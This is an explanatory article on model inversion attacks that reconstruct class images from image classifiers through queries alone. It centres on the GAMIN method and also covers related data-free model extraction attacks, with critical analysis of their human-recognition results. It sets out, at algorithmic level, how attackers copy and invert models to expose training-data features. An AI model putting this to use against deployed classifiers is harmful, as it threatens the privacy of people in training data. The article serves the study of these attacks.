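# Inverting image classifiers through queries alone with generative adversarial networks: how it works and what it recovers

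## What does it mean to invert an image classifier from its answers alone?

Model inversion means using a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct images or personal attributes like those in its training data. An image classifier is a model that takes in a picture and returns a category, such as the digit it shows or the name of the person in it. Organisations often keep the training pictures private but let outsiders query the classifier. Someone who can only send pictures and read the answers can sometimes reconstruct an image of what a category looks like. One way is to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce images.

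Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019) described such an attack in *GAMIN* (Generative Adversarial Model Inversion) and tried it on classifiers of handwritten digits and of skin colour. Later attackers mostly start from a GAN that has already learned from public photographs what a face looks like, and they recover far better pictures. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) survey these attacks in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, whose current version covers work up to April 2026. GAMIN is still a good place to begin because its attacker has no pictures.

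### Classifiers and confidence scores

A classifier is a function from inputs to a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs mostly agree with the labels on a collection of examples. A digit classifier has ten classes. Its last layer produces ten raw numbers, z₁ to z₁₀, and the softmax function turns them into scores:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

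The ten scores, called confidence scores, each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. A carelessly written 4 might get 0.70 for "4", 0.25 for "9" and very little for anything else. The label is the class with the highest score. The "target model" is the trained classifier under attack.

A classifier's scores reveal much more about it than its labels do. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measured the difference. Its simplest case was logistic regression, a two-class model with one weight per input feature plus a constant. With d features, the model has d + 1 unknowns, and each score gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model. This took 41 queries on average across the paper's data sets. With labels alone, extraction still worked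 on several kinds of model but needed up to 100 times as many queries. At the time, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores by default.

Softmax regression, the simplest type of image classifier, has one weight per pixel for each class, so the weights for a class form a kind of picture. A multilayer perceptron puts one or more layers of intermediate units between the pixels and the scores. A convolutional network begins with small filters, grids of a few weights (2 by 2 pixels in the models that GAMIN attacked), which slide across the image and record where a local pattern such as an edge occurs. Further layers combine these patterns into larger ones, and the last layers turn them into scores. Convolutional networks classify images much better than the simpler types, but their filter weights are not tied to particular places in the picture, so an attacker cannot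 read a class's appearance from them.

### What an inversion attack recovers

The basic idea is to run the classifier backwards. Write f_i(x) for the score that the target model gives to class i on image x. The attacker looks for the image that maximises it:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f_i(x)$$

If the attacker can compute the gradient (how the score changes with each pixel), the search is straightforward. The attacker starts from a neutral image, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats.

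Inversion is difficult because vast numbers of different images produce the same output. In the early face experiments, an image had 10,304 pixels and the classifier returned 40 scores. Many of the matching images look like noise to a person, yet a deep classifier may be highly confident about them; researchers call these fooling images. Attackers therefore add an image prior, meaning some knowledge of what plausible images look like. The first attacks on faces used denoising and sharpening filters for this. Today the prior is usually a generator, a network trained on public pictures to turn a list of random numbers into an image.

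*Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of inversion. The first reconstructs a particular input from the scores the classifier gave it. In the paper's example, people post their results from a face-rating service on social media, and a stranger tries to rebuild their photographs from the scores. The second, class inversion, produces an image that represents a whole class, such as a recognisable face for one name in a face recogniser's list. GAMIN performs class inversion.

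Aïvodji and colleagues describe an image recovered this way as an average of the features that characterise the class. It is usually not a copy of any training picture, and the harm depends on what the class contains. If every picture in the class shows the same person from the same angle, the average looks like that person. An average of very different cars is hard to interpret and exposes nobody.

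### Neighbouring attacks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction as separate types of privacy attack on trained models. Data reconstruction is the closest to inversion, and the other three have different goals.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced this attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). It can be damaging when the training set is a hospital's patient list. Property inference concerns the training set as a whole. Aïvodji and colleagues recount an early case in which attackers worked out that a speech recogniser had been trained on recordings of speakers of a particular dialect.

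In model extraction, the subject of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, the attacker copies a model by collecting query-and-answer pairs and fitting a second model until it gives nearly the same outputs. This can compromise privacy as well as steal intellectual property. Tramèr and colleagues also extracted a kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model that stores some of its training examples and computes its scores from them. Fitting a copy to a digit classifier of this type produced images that resembled the average training digit of each class.

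### What the attacker can see and what the attacker knows

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights, and can compute gradients exactly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the returned confidence scores, typically from a paid online service. Label-only access is more limited still, because the service returns only the top label.

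Attackers with the same black-box access can differ in prior knowledge. One who knows that the target model recognises faces, and has many images of other faces, may be much better placed than one who doesn't. Aïvodji and colleagues call the least favourable case the agnostic black-box setting, in which the attacker knows only the sizes of the input and output, and not the architecture or the kind of training data. This assumption is unusual, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Model Inversion Attacks*, treat inversion without prior knowledge as a limiting case. They point out that the pioneering studies generally had some help, such as a victim's known attributes or a public data set.

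### Why an ordinary GAN does not fit

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It consists of a generator G and a discriminator D. The generator takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. The two networks train against each other on one quantity, which D's training pushes up and G's training pushes down:

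$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when D gives real images x a high probability of being real, and the second is large when D gives generated images a low one. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each forcing the other to improve. They proved that, with unlimited capacity, the game has a single optimum, where the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every image.

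The generator learns about real pictures only through the discriminator, which needs a fresh batch of real examples for each update. An attacker who wants to discover what the training images looked like does not have them, so the first term of the formula has nothing to average over and the discriminator has nothing to compare the fakes with. An attacker who knows that the target model recognises faces can substitute other people's faces. In the agnostic setting, the attacker cannot make even this substitution and can learn only from the target model's scores on the images they choose to send.

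### From drug doses to faces

The name "model inversion" comes from medicine. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes. Medical researchers had published a linear model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height and other details. The Wisconsin team used the model in reverse, to infer a patient's genes from the dose. Their attacker knows a patient's actual dose and background, and how common each trait is among patients. The attacker fills each possible version of a gene into the patient's record and runs the record through the model. Each version is then weighted by how common it is and how closely the predicted dose matches the actual one, and the attacker guesses the version with the greatest weight.

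For the gene with the fullest reported results, such guesses were right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing from base rates. Accuracy was also about 4% higher for patients in the training data than for others. So most of the leak came from a general link between genes and dose, and a smaller part was specific to the training patients.

The method works because each gene has only a handful of variants to try, whereas there are too many possible images to try them all. In 2015 Fredrikson, with Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart, replaced the list of candidates with the gradient search described above and recovered recognisable faces from simple white-box face classifiers. They also considered an attacker limited to queries, who has to estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and watching the score. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this took about 20,600 queries for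 one recognisable face from a softmax model of 40 people. That is almost exactly two queries for each of the 10,304 pixels, as expected if the attacker nudges every pixel up and then down once. At 70 milliseconds a query, the attack takes 24 minutes.

The same approach was impractical against a multilayer perceptron, where Aïvodji and colleagues estimated it would take 50 to 80 days. If each step of the search takes 24 minutes, that is 3,000 to 4,800 steps.

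Tramèr and colleagues recovered all 40 faces from the softmax model with fewer queries by first copying the model and then inverting the copy. They sent 41,216 queries in one batch and fitted a model with 412,160 unknown weights to the answers. The copy's scores differed from the original's by roughly one part in a thousand. They then ran the white-box attack on the copy, with no further queries, and the results were visually indistinguishable from those obtained with the true model. Attacking the original directly, one face at a time, would have taken around 800,000 queries and 16 hours. Copying it first took under an hour of querying and 10 hours of computation. For a single face, the direct attack needed half as many queries.

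This shortcut depended on the attacker knowing what kind of model to fit, and on softmax regression being easy to fit. Its fitting problem has one best solution, which ordinary optimisation finds, but adding a single hidden layer removes that guarantee. On a small data set of census records, Tramèr and colleagues copied a softmax model perfectly with one query per unknown weight, while copying a small perceptron with agreement above 99.9% took five queries per weight.

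Convolutional networks were even harder to invert. Yang and colleagues found that the 2015 attack fails on them even with full access to the weights. Their own method, published early in 2019, needs only black-box access and trains a second network to turn scores back into images. To train it, the attacker needs suitable pictures, such as faces collected from the internet. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote later that year that neither the 2015 attack nor the copy-then-invert attack had been tried on a convolutional network, and that both required knowledge of the target's architecture. Nobody had yet shown an attack on a convolutional network by someone who had no pictures, did not know the network's design, and could only send queries.

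## How can a GAN be trained when the only data come from queries?

GAMIN keeps the generator of an ordinary GAN but replaces the discriminator with a surrogate, the attacker's own classifier, which learns to imitate the target model's answers. Unlike the discriminator, the surrogate can learn without real pictures. It needs only images paired with the scores the target model returned for them. The attacker can use any images, including random noise, so the private pictures affect the process only through the target model's answers.

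The surrogate also supplies a gradient. To improve a generator, the attacker must calculate how the score for a class depends on each pixel, and how each pixel depends on each of the generator's weights. Black-box access rules out the first step for the target model. The attacker can do both steps with the surrogate, which runs on their own machine, and the result is useful if the surrogate resembles the target model closely enough.

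### One round of training

To attack a target model T, the attacker trains a generator G and a surrogate S for one chosen class, so recovering all ten digits takes ten attacks. Against the digit classifiers, Aïvodji and colleagues used a G that turns a latent vector of ten numbers into a 28-by-28-pixel image. Their S was a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters, whereas the targets had 2-by-2 filters or none. They used the same G and S designs against every digit classifier to show that the attacker does not need to know T's architecture.

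Each round has six steps:

1. G turns 64 random latent vectors into a batch of images, X_G.
2. The attacker draws a second batch of 64 images, X_S, which are pure noise: every pixel is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The attacker sends both batches to T, which takes 128 queries, and records the scores, Y_G and Y_S.
4. S's weights change slightly, in the direction that lowers the surrogate loss.
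5. The attacker adjusts k, a number that appears in that loss.
6. The attacker draws new latent vectors and updates G through S, with S frozen.

For the last step, the attacker joins the two networks end to end, so that a latent vector z goes in and S's ten scores come out. Training treats this combined network as an ordinary classifier whose correct answer is always the chosen class t. Its loss is

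$$-\log S(G(z))_t$$

This loss is about 2.3 when S gives the chosen class a score of 0.1, and about 0.1 when the score is 0.9. The gradient passes back through S to the pixels and then to G's weights, but only G's weights change. If S were not frozen, training could lower the loss by making S classify every image as a "3", without changing G's images.

This step doesn't use T. The loss falls whenever S's score for "3" rises, regardless of what T would output, so S has to closely match T on images like those G produces.

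### The surrogate's loss

S learns by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one list of probabilities matches another. If T's scores for an image are y and S's are ŷ, the cross-entropy is −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ. Write L_H(X, Y) for its average over a batch X to which T gave the answers Y. The surrogate loss is then

$$L_S = L_H(X_S, Y_S) - k \cdot L_H(X_G, Y_G)$$

and after each round k changes by the rule

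$$k \leftarrow k + \lambda\,\bigl(\gamma\, L_H(X_S, Y_S) - L_H(X_G, Y_G)\bigr)$$

Aïvodji and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and γ to 0.5, and started k at 0.001. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on the noise images and 0.4 on the generated ones. Multiplying 2.0 by γ gives 1.0, which exceeds 0.4 by 0.6. Multiplying 0.6 by λ gives 0.006, so k rises from 0.001 to 0.007. If the losses stayed the same, k would reach 1 after about 170 rounds. k stops changing when the loss on generated images is half the loss on noise.

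S can be a good copy of T even with a loss of 2.0, because cross-entropy reaches zero only if T is certain of its answer and S agrees. A perfect copy has a loss of 0.69 when T splits its score evenly between two digits, and 2.3 when T spreads it evenly over all ten.

The rule comes from *BEGAN* (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017), a method for training ordinary GANs on real photographs. Its discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Training the discriminator lowers the rebuilding error on real images and raises it on generated ones, while the generator learns to make images that the autoencoder rebuilds well. In ordinary GANs, the discriminator often becomes so good at telling real images from generated ones that the generator gets no useful signal. BEGAN therefore uses k to control how heavily the discriminator's loss weights the error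 on generated images. Berthelot and colleagues describe the rule as feedback control that adjusts k slightly according to how far the two errors are from the desired ratio γ.

In BEGAN, γ also controls how varied the generated images are. Berthelot and colleagues compared values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on celebrity faces. Low values gave faces that looked too much alike, and high values gave more varied faces with more visual flaws. The researchers started k at 0, kept it between 0 and 1, and used a λ of 0.001, a tenth of GAMIN's.

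GAMIN replaces the rebuilding error with the mismatch between S and T, and it replaces the real photographs with noise. Aïvodji and colleagues adopted the rule because they had found it difficult to tell whether training had converged, and because they hoped to avoid two common GAN failures. In one, the generator's images are all so bad that it gets only negative feedback and cannot improve. In the other, a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

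### What the minus sign does

Because of the minus sign, S lowers its loss by disagreeing with T on generated images. This idea comes from GANs, where the discriminator should not easily accept the generator's images. But the attacker also needs S to agree with T on these same images, because G has nothing else to learn from.

For cross-entropy with softmax outputs, the minus sign pushes S's scores further from T's, in whichever direction they already differ. Suppose S gives a generated image 0.6 for "3". If T gives it 0.9, the extra term pushes S's score down, so G has to produce a more convincing 3. If T gives it only 0.2, the term pushes S's score up, which rewards G for an image that T does not recognise as a 3.

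With k at 0.007, S is pushed only slightly to disagree with T on generated images. A larger fixed k would be dangerous because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so S could lower its loss indefinitely by disagreeing more and more strongly. The balancing rule prevents this by lowering k once the loss on generated images exceeds half the loss on noise. In GAMIN's pseudocode, k has no lower limit, so it can also become negative. If the first round had losses of 2.0 on noise and 2.3 on generated images, k would fall from 0.001 to −0.012. The minus sign in S's loss would then act as a plus, and S would learn to agree with T on generated images.

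The pseudocode is also ambiguous about what S trains on. Its training step lists only the noise images and T's answers to them as data, but its loss, L_S, also involves the generated images. S may learn from both batches, with the generated images counting negatively, or it may fit only the noise, with the generated images affecting only the value of k. Either way, as long as k is positive, S does not learn to imitate T on generated images, so whatever it correctly captures about T comes from T's answers to noise.

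The extraction attacks of 2016 showed that noise can reveal a good deal about a simple model. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, tested the idea on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They sent it 600,000 images of random black and white pixels and trained a copy with the same architecture on its scores. The copy classified 96% of real digits correctly, compared with 99% for the original. The method worked less well on small pictures of clothing, where the copy's accuracy was 75% and the original's was 92%. The original network classified only 12 of the 600,000 noise images as sneakers, so the copy had almost no examples of that class to learn from. On a set of letters in varied typefaces, the copy did no better than guessing.

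### Which generator to keep

The attacker has no test images, so any measure of progress has to come from the queries themselves. Aïvodji and colleagues use three.

Fidelity is how closely S's scores match T's on the same inputs. For one image, they define it as

$$F = 1 - \frac{\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

where the bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers. They say that in practice they compute it as one minus the mean absolute error, but this gives very different values. Suppose T gives "3" a score of 0.9 and "8" a score of 0.1, while S gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The absolute differences add up to 0.6, so if size means the sum of absolute values, the formula gives a fidelity of 0.4. One minus the mean error over ten classes gives 0.94. Two lists of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so with ten classes the second version can never fall below 0.8. The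 published fidelities for digits go down to 0.36, so they must come from the formula.

They measure fidelity on 64 images of uniform noise, in which a pixel is equally likely to take any value in its range. This requires no private data, but it is weak evidence of how S would classify a picture of a digit, and S trains on a different type of noise. Roberts and colleagues found that the type of noise greatly affects a copy's accuracy. In a shorter experiment, with 60,000 queries for each type, a copy trained on uniform noise classified 12% of real digits correctly, and one trained on normally distributed noise classified 69% correctly. The best copy, which reached 98%, was trained on images from the Ising model, a model of magnetism that produces blotches in which neighbouring pixels tend to match, as they do in real pictures.

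The second measure, combined accuracy, is the share of generated images that S assigns to the chosen class. T may classify those images differently. An attacker could also compute the share that T assigns to the chosen class without extra queries, since every round already includes T's outputs for a batch of generated images.

The M-global score, also from BEGAN, decides which generator the attacker keeps. Aïvodji and colleagues write it as

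$$M_{\text{global}} = L_S + \lvert \gamma L_S - L_{S \circ G} \rvert$$

Here L_S means only the loss on noise, which is the first of the two terms in the full surrogate loss that L_S denoted earlier, and L_{S∘G} is the surrogate's loss on generated images. With the losses from the earlier example, M-global is 2.0 + |1.0 − 0.4| = 2.6. A low score means that S matches T well on noise and that the loss on generated images is close to half the loss on noise. The attacker saves G and S whenever the score improves, continues until the query budget runs out, and then uses the saved generator with the lowest score, so the result doesn't suffer if training later deteriorates.

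This score was better justified in BEGAN. Its main term there was the error on real photographs, and Berthelot and colleagues found that the score closely followed the visual quality of the generated faces. In GAMIN the main term is the error on static, and the score as defined does not depend on which class the attacker chose. M-global could therefore be low even if S and T both classified G's images as 8s during an attack on "3". In the digit experiments, it was an unreliable guide to which images people could recognise.

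For digits, the published M-global averages run from 0.06 to 0.19. M-global is never less than the loss on noise, and that loss is never less than T's own uncertainty, so T must have been nearly certain about most of the noise it classified. An uncertainty of 0.19 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5 between two digits. This fits earlier findings, recounted by Roberts and colleagues, that digit classifiers give confident answers to random noise.

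This confidence is a problem for inversion. Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, explain that classifiers divide the whole space of possible images, so each class includes large regions far from any natural picture, and fooling images come from these regions. Nothing in GAMIN's losses steers G away from them, and Dionysiou and colleagues judge that GAMIN's images of people do not form recognisable faces.

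### From noisy outputs to one picture

The trained generator's images are cluttered with noise. In early experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that when a class contained varied pictures, no single output came to resemble any of them, but the average of many outputs approached the class mean, the pixel-by-pixel average of the class's training images. They therefore combine many outputs into one picture:

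- G produces 1,000 images from random latent vectors.
- A Fourier transform rewrites each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. A filter then removes every pattern that does not occur in at least 90% of the images. In these experiments only the broad ones survived.
- After turning the images back into pixels, the attacker blurs each one slightly and applies an edge detector, which picks out the places where brightness changes sharply.
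- Each pixel of the final picture is the median of that pixel's values across all 1,000 processed images.

Colour images go through the procedure once for each colour channel.

The filter relies on the noise varying between outputs while the shape stays the same. The median is also less sensitive than a mean to a few extreme outputs. Together these steps act as a simple prior that an image's information is in its broad shapes and not its fine detail, which suits handwritten digits. The edge detector also replaces light and dark areas with outlines.

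### Copying a model without data

Soon after GAMIN, several groups combined a generator with a surrogate for a different purpose. Data-free model extraction aims to copy the target model, again without any of its training images, and it does not matter whether the generated images look like anything. The generator searches for inputs on which the copy and the target disagree, because those have the most to teach the copy. In Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, the copy minimises the gap between its scores and the target's, and the generator maximises the same gap. In GAMIN's notation:

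$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\text{gap}\bigl(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\bigr)\bigr]$$

The copy, S, and the generator, G, have exactly opposite aims, as in an ordinary GAN. In GAMIN, S is trained to match T on noise and to differ from it on generated images, while G is trained to produce images of one class. In MAZE, G is trained to produce images on which S differs from T, and S is then trained to match T on those images. The copy therefore learns directly from generated images, which matters most for complicated pictures. When Kariyappa and colleagues used noise alone to copy a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the copy had about a tenth of the original's accuracy, which is no better than guessing. With the generator, MAZE's copies reached between 91% and 99% of the original's accuracy on four image collections.

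The disagreement objective, unlike GAMIN's, requires T's gradient to improve G, because the gap depends on T's answers as well as S's. MAZE and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) both estimate this gradient with extra queries, as the 2015 face attack did, but they shift all the pixels at once in a random direction and check whether the gap grew. Estimating the effect of each of G's millions of weights would take far too many queries. The attacker instead estimates the gradient for the pixel values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and computes exactly how G's weights affect those values, since G is the attacker's own network.

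A single random direction gives a very poor estimate, but that is enough for training if the estimate generally points the right way. Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 10 million queries using one direction per image, but needed 20 million using ten. When they randomly reversed the estimate's sign half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

Truong and colleagues also changed how the gap between the two models is measured. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between lists of probabilities, but its gradient shrinks as the copy improves, which leaves the generator with less to learn from. Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between the raw numbers that each model computes before softmax. The target model returns only the scores, but softmax removes only a constant added to all the raw numbers,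 so taking logarithms of the scores and subtracting their mean approximately recovers them. On CIFAR-10, this change raised the copy's accuracy from 77% to 88% with 20 million queries, against 95.5% for the original. Their best attempt at reproducing MAZE reached 46% with the same number of queries.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs, their copy reached 95% accuracy with 2 million queries, and even a copy trained on random noise reached 84%. Digit classifiers are evidently much easier to copy than classifiers for photographs of objects. Digits were therefore a favourable test for GAMIN, whose surrogate learns mainly from noise.

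*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. Its goal is a copy of T that can be used to design adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make the original classifier err. The copy learns to match T on generated images, without GAMIN's minus sign. The generator learns to find images on which the copy and T disagree. It also learns, with a weight of 0.2, to make images that the copy assigns to a requested class, which is GAMIN's objective for G. Zhou and colleagues added this class term because a generator without it may produce images from only a few classes, so the copy would not learn the others. The generator has a separate branch for each class, so a single run covers all the classes, whereas GAMIN needs a new attack for each one.

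The attacker can then invert the copy, as was done with the copied softmax model in 2016. This takes many queries. GAMIN needed about 320,000 per digit on average, and the extraction attacks on photographs used tens of millions. The attacker also still faces the problem that M-global was meant to solve, since without real images they cannot tell when the copy is most accurate. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, followed one attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier in which the copy's accuracy was 51% after 7.4 million queries and 74% after 8.8 million. They attribute this to the generator, whose images change constantly, so the copy keeps having to fit a new kind of data. They therefore train the generator to preserve what its images have in common from one round to the next. With this change, the final copy reached 85% with 10 million queries that returned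 only labels, and its accuracy fluctuated much less during training.

Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that an earlier extraction method relied on information an outside attacker would rarely have. The generators in these attacks, including GAMIN's, end in a function that keeps every pixel between −1 and 1, and the earlier method had scaled the target's training images to the same range. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the scaling for every method they compared, and in their tests the attack of Truong and colleagues reached only 59% on CIFAR-10, with 30 million queries. Their experiment differs from the original in other ways too, so the scaling may not explain the whole drop. GAMIN also requires the generator's output range to match T's input range, so its attacker must know that range as well as the sizes of the input and output.

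According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), generators remain central to data-free extraction, which has spread beyond images. Their early queries are still wasteful, because a generator with random initial weights produces only noise. *DiMEx* (2026) avoids this slow start by searching for queries with a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that already produces realistic pictures. The attacker still has none of the target's training data.

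## Which handwritten digits could people recognise in the recovered images?

None of GAMIN's internal scores measures whether people can recognise a recovered image, so Aïvodji and colleagues asked 13 volunteers to identify the digits in images recovered from MNIST classifiers. The volunteers were right 55% of the time for the simplest classifier and 21% of the time for the most complex one.

### Five classifiers and thirteen people

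The MNIST collection holds 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Aïvodji and colleagues trained five target models on 60,000 of them and tested the models on the rest:

- Softmax regression has no intermediate layer. It classified 83% of the test images correctly.
- The small perceptron has one intermediate layer of 100 units and reached 91%.
- The large perceptron has two intermediate layers of 200 units each and reached 94%.
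- The one-layer convolutional network has 32 filters followed by a layer of 200 units. It reached 99%.
- The two-layer convolutional network has 32 filters, then 64 more, then 200 units. It also reached 99%.

Earlier studies of attacks on classifiers had used the same designs. The researchers wanted to avoid overfitted models, which do much better on their training pictures than on new ones. Such models are easy to invert and unlike those used in practice. Every target's training accuracy was within three percentage points of its test accuracy.

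The volunteers could name a digit or answer "unable to decide", which counted as wrong. The published percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 130, which is consistent with each of the thirteen volunteers judging one image for each of the ten digits. The table also gives the averages of the three scores that GAMIN's attacker can compute.

| Target model | Correct answers | Fidelity | Combined accuracy | M-global |
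|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 55% (72 of 130) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Small perceptron | 49% (64) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Large perceptron | 28% (37) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| One-layer convolutional | 27% (35) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Two-layer convolutional | 21% (27) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The abstract of the GAMIN paper reports success on up to 60% of labels. That figure is for softmax regression, where six of the ten digits were each recognised by more than half the volunteers. Five digits reached that level for the small perceptron, and one did for the two-layer convolutional network.

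### How much of this is guessing?

Guessing at random would give, on average, 13 correct answers out of 130. The volunteers got 27 right with the two-layer network's images, but at least seven of those were for the single digit that most people recognised. If all thirteen volunteers recognised that digit, they got 14 of the 117 answers for the other nine digits right, or 12%. If only seven did, they got 20 right, or 17%. For most of this network's images, the volunteers therefore did about as well as they would have by guessing.

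People do not guess all digits equally often. GAMIN's post-processing turns pictures into outlines, and someone who sees a vague tangle of curves may be more likely to answer "3" or "8" than "1". With the small perceptron, all thirteen volunteers recognised the 3 and nine recognised the 8, but only two recognised the 1. Guessing habits could explain part of that difference.

The researchers did not include a baseline of uninformative images, which would have shown how large that part is. They could have post-processed the output of an untrained generator, mixed the results with the real recoveries, and counted how often people still answered "3". They also published only the share of correct answers, not which digits people chose when they were wrong. Dionysiou and colleagues later added a check to their face survey, using a layout from Fredrikson's 2015 study. One question in ten showed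 a recovered face of someone who was not among the options, so people who always picked somebody would get it wrong.

The survey also used too few images, which more volunteers would not fix. There were only ten per target, so one image that everybody recognises, or nobody does, moves a target's average by ten points. The gap between softmax regression and the small perceptron is only six points. GAN training also varies from run to run, and the published table has one row per digit with no repeated runs. The closest thing to a repeat is a successful attack on a version of the small perceptron trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual examples. The drop from about half to about a quarter between the two perceptrons is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the three hardest targets is not reliable.

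### Surrogate scores and recognition

For the two-layer convolutional network, the surrogate S assigned every generated image to the intended digit, a combined accuracy of 1.00, but people recognised only a fifth of the digits. Training adjusts the generator G to raise this accuracy, so a perfect score shows that the training worked on S. It doesn't show that S predicts the target model T's outputs correctly, or that T classifies the images correctly.

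Fidelity and M-global do not depend on G in the same direct way, so they had a better chance of predicting recognition. The results for the small perceptron, digit by digit, show how they did:

| Digit | Volunteers who recognised it (of 13) | Fidelity | M-global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
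| 5 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Everyone recognised the 3 but only two people (15%) recognised the 1, although the two have almost the same fidelity. Nine people recognised the 5, which has the worst M-global score in the table, while four recognised the 0, which has the best.

Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that high fidelity is necessary for a recognisable image but not sufficient. They are clearly right that it is not sufficient, but the evidence that it is necessary comes only from the 9, which had by far the lowest fidelity and which only one person (8%) recognised. The correlation between fidelity and recognition is 0.42 over all ten digits (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but 0.01 without the 9. Lower M-global is supposed to be better, but its correlation with recognition is 0.27 in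 the opposite direction, which with ten digits is no evidence of any relation.

M-global tracks recognisability better across target classifiers, since the two with the lowest average scores are also the two whose digits people recognised most often. This is little help to an attacker, who has one target and uses the score to choose among generators saved at different points in the same attack. The survey did not test whether choosing by score gives the most recognisable digits.

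T's own answers might be a better guide because they would at least catch the cases in which S misleads G, but T can be fooled too. Dionysiou and colleagues searched for digits with a generator trained only on pictures of clothing. A digit classifier gave the resulting images scores of 0.9999, though they looked nothing like digits.

People usually recognised the 2 and the 3, and seldom the 1, whichever classifier was attacked. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that this depends on how many recognisable features a digit has. That makes sense for the 1, because GAMIN's outputs tend towards the class mean, and averaging single strokes written at different slants gives a smear. The explanation fits the small perceptron's other results less well. Eight people recognised the 7, which is nearly as plain as a 1, but only three recognised the 4 and three the 6, which have more features.

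### Why were the convolutional networks harder?

Raising a softmax regression's score for "3" more or less draws the digit, because the model's weights for a class already form a kind of picture. Aïvodji and colleagues say the link between the picture and the decision is less direct in deeper models, and the images recovered from convolutional networks are blurred and abstract. They conclude that more complex models resist inversion better.

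The survey supports this only in part. The number of correct answers fell most, from 64 to 37, between the two perceptrons, neither of which has any filters. People gave two fewer correct answers for the one-layer convolutional network than for the large perceptron. If anything made the difference, it was the large perceptron's added depth or something that came with it, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of convolution itself.

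Test accuracy also rises down the list of targets, from 83% to 99%. The surrogate's ability to imitate the target changes too. S is itself a convolutional network with two layers of filters, yet it was worst at imitating the two-layer convolutional target, whose design is closest to its own. The number of weights does not rise steadily down the list. Softmax regression has 7,850, the large perceptron about 199,000 and the one-layer convolutional network over a million. The two-layer network has only about half as many as the one-layer network, because it shrinks the image a second time before the layer of 200 units.

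Accuracy is the easiest of these to isolate, because one can train a single design to several levels of accuracy and attack each version. *The Secret Revealer* (2019), which attacks face classifiers by searching a generator trained on public pictures, did this by varying the number of training pictures per person and by switching two common training aids on and off. On each architecture tested, the more accurate models were generally easier to invert. The benchmark *MIBench* (2024) found the same pattern for most of the newer attacks it covered.

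In GAMIN's survey, by contrast, recognition fell as the classifier's accuracy rose. Both findings can hold. A more accurate classifier has presumably learned more about what each class looks like, and an attacker with a good image prior can use that. GAMIN's attacker has no such prior and may only find fooling images that the classifier labels more confidently. Still, the face experiments make it unlikely that high accuracy alone protects a model.

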